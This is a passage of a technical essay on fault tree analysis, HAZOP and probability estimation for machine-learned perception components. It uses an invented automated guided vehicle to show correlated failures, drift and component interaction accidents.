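Their sum is 0.000011, or 1.1 collisions in 100,000 encounters. Adding them slightly overcounts (the exact figure is 1.099). Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the events are independent, which is a big assumption for parts that sense the same scene.

Even without the numbers, the cut sets show that improving the scanner reduces the whole risk in proportion, because the scanner is in both of them, while a better detector helps with only one. They also show the effect of assuming that the brakes work. The controller and the scanner both rely on the brakes to stop the vehicle, so in a fuller tree {brakes fail} would be a cut set by itself. If the brakes failed in one encounter in 100,000, the total risk would nearly double.

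### From a HAZOP row to a branch

Someone still has to identify the events in the fault tree. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues take them from a HAZOP. Their main case study is a simulated underwater vehicle that uses a neural network to recognise objects as it inspects assets such as pipes, and then docks by itself.

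The analysis begins with properties that the people involved want the mission to have, such as keeping a safe distance from every asset, and uses HAZOP to look for deviations. One row of the HAZOP table covers the data that flows from object detection to obstacle avoidance and path planning. The attribute is "data value", the guide word is "wrong value" and the cause is misclassification. The listed consequences are erratic navigation, an unsafe distance to assets, a collision with assets and a failed inspection. The mitigations include guidance by sound and a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects.

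A fault tree traces the steps that lead to a single top event, so this row can't go straight into one. Dong and colleagues therefore add a stage called hazard scenario modelling, in which the analyst writes out the chain of events that connects one cause from the worksheet to one consequence through the parts of the vehicle. In their example, the misclassification of an asset becomes a basic event and the loss of a safe distance becomes the top event, with three intermediate events between them. Each chain forms one path in the tree, and the analyst adds gates where paths meet.

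For the AGV, a HAZOP row about a person crouching on a wet floor might give this chain: the detector doesn't report the person, the planner keeps its path through them, the controller doesn't command a stop, and the AGV hits them. The worksheet mentions the laser scanner only in its safeguards column. In the tree, the scanner's failure becomes an event under an AND gate. The analyst has to work out that gate from the vehicle's design, since a HAZOP row doesn't record which events must occur together.

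The procedure contains two loops. A mitigation may introduce a new property, which then needs its own HAZOP. If the finished tree gives too high a probability for the top event, the developers may have to retrain the network and recalculate the probability.

The wording of the properties in this study shows how a top event can omit a serious failure. The safe-distance property applies "once an asset is detected and recognised", and the no-collision property covers obstacles that the vehicle has perceived. Under a literal reading, a vehicle that ran into a pipe without ever detecting it would violate neither, though it might violate another property, which requires it to recognise every asset due for inspection. Dong and colleagues presumably meant to include such a collision, but an analyst who formed the top event by negating either property would exclude the detector's worst error from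 the whole tree.

The published tree is partial, with clouds in place of the omitted branches. It explains the procedure well, but it can't show how many causes the procedure would find. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) mentions another method that draws on both HAZOP and fault trees, called Automation Risk. Its developers designed it for cars, and others have since applied it to ships.

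### Where the branch stops

Neurohr and colleagues also remark that fault tree analysis is especially effective for systems dominated by hardware. For example, an analyst studying the AGV's brakes can write "brake line ruptured" below "brakes do not respond", and "line corroded" below that. But the analyst has no such physical mechanism to write below "detector misses person", because the network can err when nothing is broken.

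Pai (2025) points out in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that a trained network always gives the same output for the same input, so the randomness in the basic event comes from which inputs the network receives. For the AGV, "detector misses person" therefore means "the vehicle meets a scene that the detector gets wrong".

Stopping at the learned component is acceptable by the handbooks' standards. Stamatelatos and colleagues think analysts more often make trees too deep than too shallow. For example, a valve has over a hundred parts, and a tree that listed them all would be hard to read and would need data that nobody has. Vesely and colleagues advise stopping at components for which failure data are obtainable, and testers can obtain such data for a detector by counting its misses. However, the NASA manual requires analysts to break an event down further if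 they can't show that it is independent of the others in the tree. They would often be unable to show this for two learned components that share training data.

The handbooks also have two symbols for the bottom of a branch. A circle marks an event that needs no further development, and a diamond marks one that the analyst has left undeveloped because it matters little or the information isn't available. "Detector misses person" should probably be a diamond, because a circle would suggest that the branch is complete.

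Before developing the tree further, the analyst should define "misses". Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. The learned component confirms a sign only if it detects one in enough of the 12 camera images taken in a short window, so it can miss the sign in one image and still confirm it. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, with three seconds for the pilot to react and a deceleration of six metres per second squared, the aircraft needs about 66 metres to stop. The system must detect signs from 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the whole window.

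An earlier study of the same system placed the confirmation step in the braking controller and called its failure a failure to track signs, but Pai moves the step into the learned component. The AGV tree has the same ambiguity. If the detector reports a person in two images and then loses them, the analyst could call this a miss or a dropped track. The analyst has to define the two events so that this error counts as only one of them, or it might appear in both places or in neither.

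### Dividing the miss further

An analyst can break the miss down further by input condition. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) does this for an automated vehicle's perception system with two types of sensor that back each other up. Its basic events include triggering conditions, each of which activates an insufficiency in a sensor. On the AGV, "detector misses person" would need both "person stands in low sun" and "detector misses this person in low sun". For cases like this, where a condition leads to the event above it only some of the time, the handbooks have a special AND gate called the INHIBIT gate.

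Suppose that half of the encounters at the loading door take place in low sun, when the earlier hypothetical detector misses one person in 50, compared with one in 10,000 otherwise. The overall probability of a miss is then about 0.01, as in the earlier calculation, and nearly all the misses happen in low sun. A blind over the door would reduce the risk from 1.1 collisions in 100,000 encounters to about 1.1 in a million, and most of the remaining risk would come from dropped tracks. Dividing misses by conditions such as low sun is probably the most useful division for a factory, because somebody can go to the door and check the conditions there.

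This approach has two weaknesses. Nobody can list every condition, so the tree also needs a branch for misses in the unlisted ones. An ordinary fault tree also treats its basic events as independent, but conditions such as rain, poor light and a wet floor tend to occur together. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* therefore proposes a less restrictive kind of diagram, though its example does not use data from a real perception system.

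Dong and colleagues suggest using types of misclassification as basic events. The AGV's detector might report nothing, report a pallet where a person is standing, or report the person in the wrong place. These belong under an OR gate because each is a more specific version of the same error. The division also helps an analyst set aside harmless errors. In Dong and colleagues' example, classifying a red traffic light as green is critical for safety, while classifying a green one as red only affects performance. But dividing errors by type doesn't solve the stopping problem, because "detector takes person for pallet" has no more of an underlying mechanism to analyze than "detector misses person".

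The last option is to divide the miss by its cause in development, such as "few training images show anyone crouching". This helps developers see what to redo. But the gap in the training data existed before the encounter, so it isn't an event in it, and the AGV has driven safely past most people despite the gap. The gap can cause a miss only when a person is crouching, and even then a miss isn't certain.

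The best branch may join a development cause to an input condition with an AND gate. These correspond to the insufficiency and the triggering condition in ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard. The developers can address the first by adding images of crouching people to the training data, or the factory can address the second by moving the parts bin that makes people crouch in the aisle.

### The same cause in two places

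Chambers's collision tree for the HSE has eleven numbered base events. Several are general labels such as "concept drift". "Insufficient or biased training data" appears under two branches, as "Base 2" both times.

An event can normally appear more than once in a fault tree. Stamatelatos and colleagues draw a tree for a system that fails if any two of its three parallel trains of equipment fail, and each train's failure appears in two places. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) notes that a fault tree need not be a tree in the mathematical sense, since one event can feed several gates. The analyst must treat all appearances of an event as the same event when working out the cut sets.

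To see why, suppose the AGV had two learned detectors, one for camera images and one for lidar, and missed a person only if both of them did. (This is a constructed example and not a reading of Chambers's figure.) Let T be the event that the person is of a kind missing from training data that the two detectors share. Let A and B be misses that each detector makes for reasons of its own. Then

(T OR A) AND (T OR B) = T OR (A AND B),

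and T is a cut set by itself. The vehicle has two detectors on paper, but the second adds no protection for anyone who falls into the gap. With a probability of 0.01 for T and 0.001 each for A and B, the chance that both detectors miss the person is just over 0.01. An analyst who mistook the two appearances of T for separate events would multiply 0.011 by 0.011 and get about 0.00012, which is some 80 times too low. If the two branches met at an OR gate instead, counting T twice would only make the result too high.

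Using the same label twice is right only if both boxes refer to the same data. A path planner and an obstacle detector, for example, might well learn from different datasets. The two gaps would then need separate labels, or the analyst would merge two causes into one. Chambers's wording is too general to show whether the data is the same. It also breaks the handbooks' rule about stating what the fault is and when it occurs, since almost any training data is insufficient for something.

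No box in the tree names the laser scanners or the emergency stop. Chambers lists these in a separate table of protective layers, so the tree mostly covers how the controller could go wrong, and much less why nothing caught the error. To cover both, an analyst would have to put the failure of each protection under an AND gate with the controller's error, then check whether both depend on the same training data. According to Chambers's table, one of the protections, an anomaly detector inside the AGV, could fail together with the main AI if the developers trained them on similar data.

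## How probabilities are assigned to a learned component

The AGV's fault tree used an invented probability of 0.01 that the detector would miss a person in one encounter. An engineer could look up how often similar brake lines have ruptured, but a newly trained detector has no such history, and how often it errs depends on its inputs. A real figure therefore has to account for both the detector's weaknesses and the place where it will be used.

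### Weighting errors by how often they come up

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* contains a detailed proposal. In it, Dong and colleagues define the *probability of misclassification per random input* as

λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx.

Here x is one possible input, such as a camera image. I(x) is 1 if the network misclassifies that input and 0 otherwise. Op(x) is the *operational profile*, the probability distribution of the inputs the system will receive in use. The integral is therefore the total probability of the inputs that the network misclassifies. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) treats this as equivalent to the "probability of failure on demand" already used for conventional safety equipment, so it can serve as the probability of a basic event.

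The earlier calculation about low sun was a crude version of this, with only two kinds of input.

Nobody can compute the integral exactly, because that would require knowing the correct answer for every possible image. Dong and colleagues approximate it in four steps. In their running example, a network classifies points in a square from an artificial dataset.

1. They divide the square into cells so small that all the points in a cell should have the same correct label. The closest two points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so they made the cells 0.004 wide, which gave 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
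2. They estimate how much of the operational profile falls in each cell by smoothing the collected points into a continuous density.
3. They draw random points within each cell and count how many the network misclassifies.
4. They multiply each cell's error rate by its share of the profile and add up the results.

The estimate was 0.0049, although the network had misclassified 0.018 of the ordinary test data, nearly four times as much. Dong and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the network is robust, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change its output. But the difference could also come from how they label cells that contain no collected data. They use the network's own majority vote as the correct label, so a network that is wrong throughout such a cell would get a perfect score there. Until someone has checked those cells, 0.018 seems the safer figure to put in a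 fault tree.

The published upper bound (at 97.5% confidence) is 0.004899, which is barely above the estimate and looks too tight. By the paper's formula, the variance printed beside it would give a bound of about 0.0088, so the variance column may contain standard deviations. Either way, the test error is far above the bound, so the uncertainty about the assumptions must be much larger than the statistical uncertainty.

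The method has seven assumptions:

- Inputs with different correct labels are always some minimum distance apart, and the data are good enough to estimate it.
- The collected data represent the operational profile.
- All inputs in a small enough cell share one correct label.
- The network does better than random guessing in every cell.
- Inputs are spread evenly within a cell.
- The estimates for the cells are independent of one another.
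- For images, most of the uncertainty comes from examining only a sample of the cells.

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are questionable. Developers often collect equal amounts of data for each class, even if some classes are rare in use, so the data may not match the operational profile. The assumption about guessing is strong if the network performs very badly in some regions, and independence between cells is hard to justify.

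Images are harder to divide into cells. Each image from the simulated underwater vehicle consists of 196,608 numbers, and splitting each number's range in two would already produce more cells than anyone could examine. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image to eight numbers before estimating the profile, and test only a random sample of small regions. Their estimate covers only classification. They leave localisation, timing and tracking for later, so an AGV detector that reported a person late or in the wrong place would need further estimates.

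### How many trials a small probability takes

The simpler approach is to test the detector and count its misses. Suppose it misses nobody in n trials. If its true miss probability were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

A claim of at most one miss in 100 needs 300 trials without a miss. A claim of at most one in 100,000 needs about 300,000, or about 474,000 if one miss occurs. A team that staged one encounter a minute, day and night, would need about seven months to run 300,000 trials, and would have to vary the people, postures, clothing and light in the same proportions as on the shop floor.

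Some proposed targets are stricter still. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) discusses the claim that a system detects a person on railway tracks with a sensitivity of 99.9999%, and notes that this means a person in the expected operating environment. By the same formula, supporting that claim would take three million trials in that environment without a miss. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) calculates how many labelled images it would take to show directly that a car's perception is safe enough compared with human drivers. Even under its most favourable assumptions, the answer is 1.5 trillion. Labelling them would cost about 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

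### Successive frames

Video frames are not independent trials, because neighbouring frames show almost the same scene. Counting each frame as a trial would let a test team collect numbers much faster, since 300,000 frames take less than three hours to record at 30 frames a second. But if frames were independent, a detector that misses a person in 1% of them would miss the same person for one second (30 successive frames) with a probability of 0.01³⁰, or 10⁻⁶⁰. The real probability is much higher, because someone crouching in a shadow in one frame will almost certainly still be there in the next.

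The general reason, according to *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019), is that detection depends mainly on features of the object and its surroundings that persist over time. The paper therefore gives each object a hidden state, detectable or not, that changes only occasionally. If the miss rate stays at 1% but 90% of misses are followed by another, the probability of 30 misses in a row is 0.01 × 0.9²⁹, or about one in 2,000.

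Long runs of missed detections are the ones that cause collisions. In a worked case from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the car's tracker forgets a stopped car after nine successive misses, and five more lead to a crash. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle. Detecting the other vehicle more often stopped reducing collisions once it was detected about 75% of the time. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect.

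The event in the AGV's tree should therefore be "detector misses the person for so long that the AGV can't stop in time", and each trial should be a whole encounter. A supplier's miss rate per frame can't be used directly in the tree. *The missing link* (2021) proposes a formula to connect the per-frame rate to the probability per encounter, but the formula may have to change with the conditions, since rain can cause a sequence of errors.

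Zhao and colleagues report a belief that dependence between successive demands is negligible when failures are rare, though they want further study. This is easier to accept for encounters an hour apart than for successive frames. But even separate encounters can be very similar, as when the same worker crosses the same aisle twenty times a shift in the same dark jacket.

### One cause that affects two parts

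A miss causes a collision in the AGV's tree only if the laser-scanner stop fails too. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.001 gave one such joint failure in 100,000 encounters. Now suppose that glare from the loading door affects both the camera and the scanner. Let it occur in 1% of encounters, and let the detector then miss half of all people and the scanner fail 5% of the time. The rates outside glare have to be lower, so that the overall rates stay at 0.01 and 0.001:

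| | Share of encounters | Detector misses | Scanner fails | Both occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.00025 |
| No glare | 0.99 | 0.00505 | 0.000505 | 0.0000025 |
| Overall | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00025 |

The joint probability is about 2.5 in 10,000, roughly 25 times what it would be if the failures were independent. Testing each part separately would not reveal the problem, because each has exactly the failure rate the analyst put in the tree. The table also changes which improvements are worth making. Halving the detector's misses outside glare would cut its overall miss rate by a quarter but joint failures by only half a per cent.

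It takes very little correlation to do this. The correlation coefficient between the two failures in this example is only about 0.08, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that they always occur together. For two parts with the same small failure probability p and a correlation of ρ, Gottschalk and colleagues give the joint probability as roughly

ρp + p².

When p is small, the first term is much larger than the second unless ρ is also tiny. This undermines the main hope for avoiding huge test programmes, which is to combine two independent parts and test each to a modest standard. In the best case for cars, two independent subsystems would reduce the required images from 1.5 trillion to about 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 would raise that to about 37 billion. Showing that the correlation is low enough would take about as much data as testing the whole system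 directly.

### Errors that different models share

Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and everyday objects, and measured how correlated their errors were. When the two networks had the same design and training data, the correlation was 0.71 for letters and 0.73 for objects. With separate training data, slightly different designs and different starting weights, it was still 0.58 and 0.65. Nearly all of the reduction came from separating the data. These were simple networks with many errors, and the two designs differed by only one layer, so the figures may not carry over to a good person detector, but they are all far above 0.01.

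*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* gives an example in which two detectors with different cameras each find 85% of vehicles. The claimed probability that both miss a vehicle is 2% (0.15 × 0.15). If their errors had a correlation of 0.58, both would miss almost 10% of vehicles. However, the template calls for test results that demonstrate independence, and according to a footnote, the probability depends on conditions such as weather and time of day.

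Detectors with more varied designs share fewer errors. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran several detectors on the same images from a driving simulator and measured the errors common to every detector in a group, which no voting rule could correct. On average, a single detector erred on about 19% of the objects in an image, counting both missed objects and false alarms. Five detectors of different designs shared errors on 4.4%. Two closely related detectors from the YOLO family shared errors on 15.6%, compared with 7.1% for the most complementary pair. Choosing different designs is clearly worthwhile, but multiplying the five detectors' error rates together would underestimate the errors they share.

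Recent studies of language models have found the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer considerably more often than the third of the time expected from random errors, and this agreement was higher between accurate models. This suggests that better models will not necessarily make better backups for one another. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the models estimated quantities, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme values.

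Buying the second model from another supplier may not help much. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found no clear difference between same-family models and others, although *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found more agreement between models from the same company. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found that asking one model repeatedly produces near-clones, and that committees of different models still have substantially correlated errors.

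Using different kinds of sensor is more promising, and *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) makes the case for it. Bad weather affects cameras but has much less effect on radar, while irrelevant metal objects can confuse radar but rarely confuse cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but the camera may miss a real object while the lidar may report one that isn't there. The two sensors' misses would then be approximately independent.

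This argument is good but limited, because lidar has trouble with real objects too, such as the retro-reflectors that Zendel and colleagues tested. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) adds that radar and lidar may both miss a stationary object because the software struggles to separate it from the background. A person standing still beside a pallet could be such an object. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) finds it reasonable to assume independence for isolated conditions, such as sunlight that blinds only the camera. The assumption is less reasonable when a software fault delays or freezes the data before the system combines them, or when bad conditions coincide with a worn or displaced sensor.

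### The HSE protection layers

Chambers includes a table in the style of layer of protection analysis, a method from the process industries. The analyst estimates how often a dangerous event starts and multiplies this by the probability that each protection fails. In the first scenario, concept drift causes a navigation error on the AGV once in ten years. The columns on the right show what happens if two of the layers are weaker than they look:

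| | Chambers | Anomaly detector fails with the main model | Lidar layer also ten times weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation errors per year | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Anomaly detector fails | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remote override fails | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Lidar collision avoidance fails | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Emergency stop fails | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Collisions per year | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |

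The target is 0.00001 a year, so Chambers's figures leave a tenfold margin. That margin disappears if similar training data makes the anomaly detector fail whenever the main model does. If the lidar layer is also ten times weaker, the result is ten times the target.

The lidar layer might well be weaker. Chambers rates it as diverse because it has a different type of sensor and a different algorithm, but the AGV's main controller already uses lidar along with its cameras, so a wet floor or a dusty lens cover could affect both. The override and the emergency stop also both depend on someone noticing the problem. Chambers notes that the remote operator may be tired or slow, but calls the stop button independent because it doesn't rely on the AI's software. If the same person has to use both, counting them as two layers adds another factor of ten that may not exist.

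The starting frequencies matter just as much. In the second scenario, a person unexpectedly enters the AGV's path, also once in ten years, which gives one collision in ten million years against a target of one in a million. On a busy shop floor, people probably step in front of the vehicle far more often. If they did so once every working day, that would be about 2,500 times as often, and the result would be some 250 times over the target even if every layer were independent.

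Chambers rightly concludes that independence between the layers "cannot be assumed", but the table's results come from multiplying the layers' values as though they were independent. The worksheet is only conceptual, so its numbers may be placeholders. A factory that copied the format would still need evidence to justify each multiplication.

### Drift

Even a perfect estimate would become outdated, because concept drift changes the operational profile. If low sun affected a tenth of the AGV's encounters instead of half, the detector's miss rate would fall from 0.01 to about 0.002. The rate could equally rise as winter approached. Unfamiliar inputs are a bigger problem, because nobody has measured an error rate for them.

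Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a constant failure probability assumes a frozen system in an unchanging environment. Chambers's first scenario is therefore odd, because it assigns a fixed frequency of 0.1 a year to its starting event, an error caused by drift. It does not indicate how fast the environment is changing or when the figure needs revising.

Waiting for accidents is a poor way to notice drift. Suppose the detector's miss rate rises from one in 100,000 encounters to one in 10,000. At 100 encounters a day, the first miss would take over three months on average, and people might not notice it if the laser scanner stopped the vehicle. The factory could at least record every scanner stop where the detector had reported no one, and have someone check whether a person was there.

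Dong and colleagues suggest re-estimating the operational profile from the data that arrive during use, and raising an alarm for sudden changes. Nobody has to label the images first. This can show that the AGV has started to encounter unfamiliar scenes, but not how many of them the detector gets wrong.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) goes further and argues that analysts can't simply derive an AI system's failure probability from those of its components. It compares modelling modern AI to modelling a controller whose logic could rewrite itself during operation. The comparison may be apt for systems that find new ways to pursue an objective, but it seems overstated for a person detector whose network stays the same until someone updates it. Even with a fixed network, the AGV's failure probability is hard to assign because the factory changes.

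### Bounds, common-cause factors and rankings

Even if an analyst knows nothing about how the failures of two parts depend on each other, the probability that both fail can't exceed the smaller of their individual failure probabilities. For the AGV, that limit is 0.001, the scanner's failure probability. This is 100 times the figure calculated by assuming independence, but it requires no assumption about glare. If the factory can accept a probability of 0.001, the analyst doesn't need to estimate the correlation.

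Zhao and colleagues propose a similar caution for the failure rate of a single network. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, starts from a limited statement such as "we are 90% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000". Many probability distributions fit that statement, so the method picks the one that gives the most pessimistic prediction and then updates it with records of failure-free use. This avoids unjustified optimism in the starting beliefs. The published versions still require independent trials and an unchanging profile, so they don't protect against drift.

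Engineers also use *common-cause factors*, the fraction of one part's failures that coincide with another's. In the glare example, a quarter of the scanner's failures coincide with a miss, so the factor is 0.25 and the joint probability is 0.001 × 0.25. The factor is easy to add to a fault tree, but engineers have to estimate it, and the estimate is valid only for similar conditions. If the factory fitted a blind that removed the glare, the factor would fall from 0.25 to about 0.005.

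Another option is to treat the probability as a requirement. In Pai's fault tree for the taxiing aircraft, the learned component's insufficient performance is a basic event with its own probability budget, alongside random hardware failures. Combined, the budgets must give an acceptable probability for the top event. This gives developers a target, but it still takes about 300,000 trials without a failure to support a claim that the component meets a budget of one in 100,000.

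A factory could instead ignore the absolute values and use the tree only to rank its options. Dong and colleagues recommend trying different probabilities to see which changes matter most. This requires less accurate data, but dependence between failures can change the ranking too. Suppose, as before, that the AGV's brakes fail in one encounter in 100,000. If the detector and the scanner fail independently, their joint failure is as likely as a brake failure, and perfect brakes would prevent about twice as many collisions as a blind over the loading door. If the scanner instead fails 5% of the time in glare, the blind would prevent about 25 times as many collisions as perfect brakes.

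The factory could answer that question by testing the scanner in glare a few hundred times. A scanner with a 5% failure rate would fail about 15 times in 300 trials, while no failures would put the rate below about 1%. Supporting a rate of one miss in 100,000 would take a thousand times as many trials. However, the glare test works only because someone already suspects that glare is a problem.

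## Why interaction hazards escape both methods

A factory that suspects glare can test for it, but other hazards arise even when every part meets its specification, so there is no suspect part to test. The case below and its figures are invented.

### A collision in which nothing fails

The new AGV errs on the side of stopping. Its camera is high enough to see a person's head and shoulders over a loaded pallet, and the vehicle stops when the detector reports someone there. It also stops for coats and stacked boxes. Operators can press a button to override a stop, and their instructions allow this once they have seen that the path is clear.

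In the first month, the AGV stops 1,000 times beside pallets. In 950 cases nobody is there, and an operator overrides the stop. In the other 50, the detector correctly detects a person. Ten of these people walk away, and the vehicle moves off by itself. The other 40 step back behind the pallet, and an operator sees that they are out of the path and overrides the stop.

The software logs every override as a false stop. Each month the supplier retrains the detector, using images from these stops as examples of scenes with no person, so that the vehicle will stop less often for coats. The first month's log supplies 990 such images, but 40 of them show somebody beside a pallet. Training on those 40 makes the detector slightly worse at reporting people beside pallets. Suppose each retraining reduces the share of these people it reports to nine-tenths of its previous value. If the detector initially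 reported 95% of them, it would report about half after six months (0.95 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.50).

Nothing in the log corrects this. When the AGV drives past someone without stopping, there is no stop to override, and so no entry.

The acceptance test doesn't catch it either. The specification allows one miss in 100 encounters, and people beside pallets make up one test encounter in 200. Missing half of them adds 0.25 percentage points to the miss rate. If the detector misses 0.3% of everyone else, its total miss rate is about 0.55%, so it passes.

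A person is standing behind a pallet, and the detector doesn't report them. The AGV continues at 1.5 metres per second, and the person steps out 0.8 metres in front of it. The laser scanner, which is near the floor, detects their legs and triggers a stop immediately. The brakes stop the vehicle within one metre, as specified, but that is 20 centimetres more than the distance available.

### Safety as a property of the system

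Nancy Leveson of MIT calls this kind of event a component interaction accident. Her argument in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) starts from the premise that a component has failed only if it does not meet its requirements. If a driver brakes too late to avoid the car in front, we would not say that the brakes failed, because they were not designed to stop a car in that distance. The AGV's brakes did not fail either, for the same reason.

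Reliable parts can make an unsafe system. One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software shut down the descent engines early because of an expected but spurious signal from the landing legs. Unreliable parts can also make a safe system, because designers can make a part fail into a safe state. Leveson concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, and that engineers must control safety at the level of the whole system.

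For example, suppose the AGV's operators had a second button, labelled "person present", and the supplier left those images out of the "no person" set. The original detector, the scanner and the brakes would be the same, but this hazard would be gone. Nobody could have discovered the difference by examining the detector when it arrived.

The log met its specification even when it recorded 40 people as false stops, because it was specified to record every override as a false stop. One could say that the specification failed, and Leveson would call this an error in the design of the system, so the dispute over whether something failed is partly about words. The distinction still matters in practice, because a tester can check a part against a written requirement but not against one that nobody wrote.

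She considers fault trees inadequate for safety "if they focus on component failure". Leveson is less careful in her slides *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements*, which list both fault trees and HAZOP among the techniques that assume a chain of failure events. That describes HAZOP badly, since a deviation can occur without anything having failed.

### No failures, no cut set

For fault trees, it is possible to show exactly what her condition means. Take a tree whose basic events are all component failures, joined by AND and OR gates. Now suppose that no component fails, so that every basic event is false. An OR gate with only false inputs is false, and so is an AND gate. The lowest gates are therefore false, which makes the gates above them false, and so on up to the top event. If the tree computes the top event as f(e₁, …, eₙ), where each e is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise,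 then

f(0, …, 0) = 0.

Such a tree implies that an accident without failures can't happen. None of its cut sets describes one, so better failure data would make no difference.

The AGV's tree had the cut set {miss, scanner fails}. In the new collision, the scanner worked, but too late. An analyst could cover this case by rewording "scanner fails" as "laser scanner does not stop the vehicle in time". Stamatelatos and colleagues allow a tree to include human errors, software errors and "any other pertinent events", so the method does not forbid this. The proof therefore applies only to trees made up entirely of component failures, which are common.

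The analyst could also add "override log biases retraining" as a basic event and join it by an AND gate to "person steps out from behind a pallet less than a metre ahead". Strictly, the gate needs a third event, because the retrained detector still reports half of these people. The result is an ordinary cut set, but the analyst has to think of the override log before adding it.

The usual steps probably wouldn't lead there. An analyst looking for immediate causes would go from the collision to the missing command, and then to the detector's miss. Testers can count misses, so the handbooks advise stopping at that point, and the override log is further down. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson explains that accident investigators may stop tracing causes backwards because they reach a familiar kind of event, reach one that somebody can correct, or run out of information. She also cites the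 safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who suggested that it is hard to continue the trace "through" a human. An analyst who did reach the override button might well write "operator error" and stop, although the operators had followed their instructions.

### Loops, timing and gradual change

Suppose the analyst does continue. The detector misses people beside pallets because the training images had wrong labels. The labels were wrong because operators overrode the stops, which they did because the AGV stopped too often. It stopped too often because the detector was too sensitive, so the trace leads back to the detector, but to the opposite problem.

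An event in a fault tree can't be one of its own causes, so the analyst has to cut the loop. The NASA handbook includes guidance on how to do this. One way is to treat each month's detector as a separate component, so that January's excessive stops affect February's training. This is legitimate, but the tree grows with every retraining, and the analyst must decide how many months to draw before knowing when the detector becomes dangerous.

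Timing is less of a problem for fault trees than critics sometimes suggest. Stamatelatos and colleagues cover dynamic fault trees, in which some gates depend on the order of events. A tree can also include the event "person steps out less than a metre ahead", but someone has to work out separately that one metre is the distance that matters.

Gradual change fits much worse, because an event either occurs or doesn't. The analyst might define the event as "detector reports fewer than 70% of people beside pallets". In the example, the detector reports 77% of them after the second retraining and 69% after the third, so the event occurs in the third month, even though the detection rate fell slightly more in each of the two months before.

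Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, raise this problem for AI systems that write code inside the companies that develop them. They object that fault tree analysis assumes a clear triggering event, which may not exist if people lose control gradually. They also found, from public documents about such companies, that code review checks each change separately and not the cumulative effect on security policy. The AGV's monthly acceptance test has the same weakness, since it compares each new detector with a fixed limit and never with the detector of six months ago. Carlucci and colleagues rejected fault trees and HAZOP on methodological grounds, without trying either on their scenario.

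### One deviation at a time

A HAZOP team would examine the parts of the AGV's system individually. With the design intents written in the most literal way, the worksheet would have little to record:

| Node | Design intent | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's reports | Miss at most one person in 100 | Misses about 0.55 in 100 |
| Override button | Restart the vehicle when an operator sees a clear path | Does so |
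| Log | Record every override as a false stop | Does so |
| Retraining | Reduce the number of false stops | Does so |
| Scanner and brakes | Stop within one metre of detecting an obstacle | Do so |

This collision happens without any departure from intent. The guide words would still produce deviations, such as "no log entry" or "late restart", and some would matter, but not for this collision.

Other interaction hazards do involve deviations, but only in combination. A detector's report might be slightly late while oil on the floor makes the braking distance slightly longer, and either might be harmless without the other. Suppose the AGV's system has 20 nodes with three properties each, and the team uses eight guide words. That gives

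20 × 3 × 8 = 480 deviations,

which takes 40 hours at five minutes each. The number of pairs is

480 × 479 / 2 = 114,960,

which would take 9,580 hours, or more than four and a half years of 40-hour weeks. There are over 18 million groups of three.

Leaving out nonsensical pairs in which both deviations affect the same property, such as "more speed" with "less speed", would remove only 1,680 pairs. Considering only directly connected nodes would remove many more. If each node connects to three others, there are 30 connections with 24 × 24 pairs each, or 17,280 pairs. Reviewing these would still take 1,440 hours, and the team would miss combinations of deviations at nodes with no direct connection.

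Even single deviations are numerous. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) applies guide words to a robot that helps patients stand and walk. One of the robot's 15 uses, helping a patient stand up, has nine conditions, and applying six guide words to each gives 54 possible deviations.

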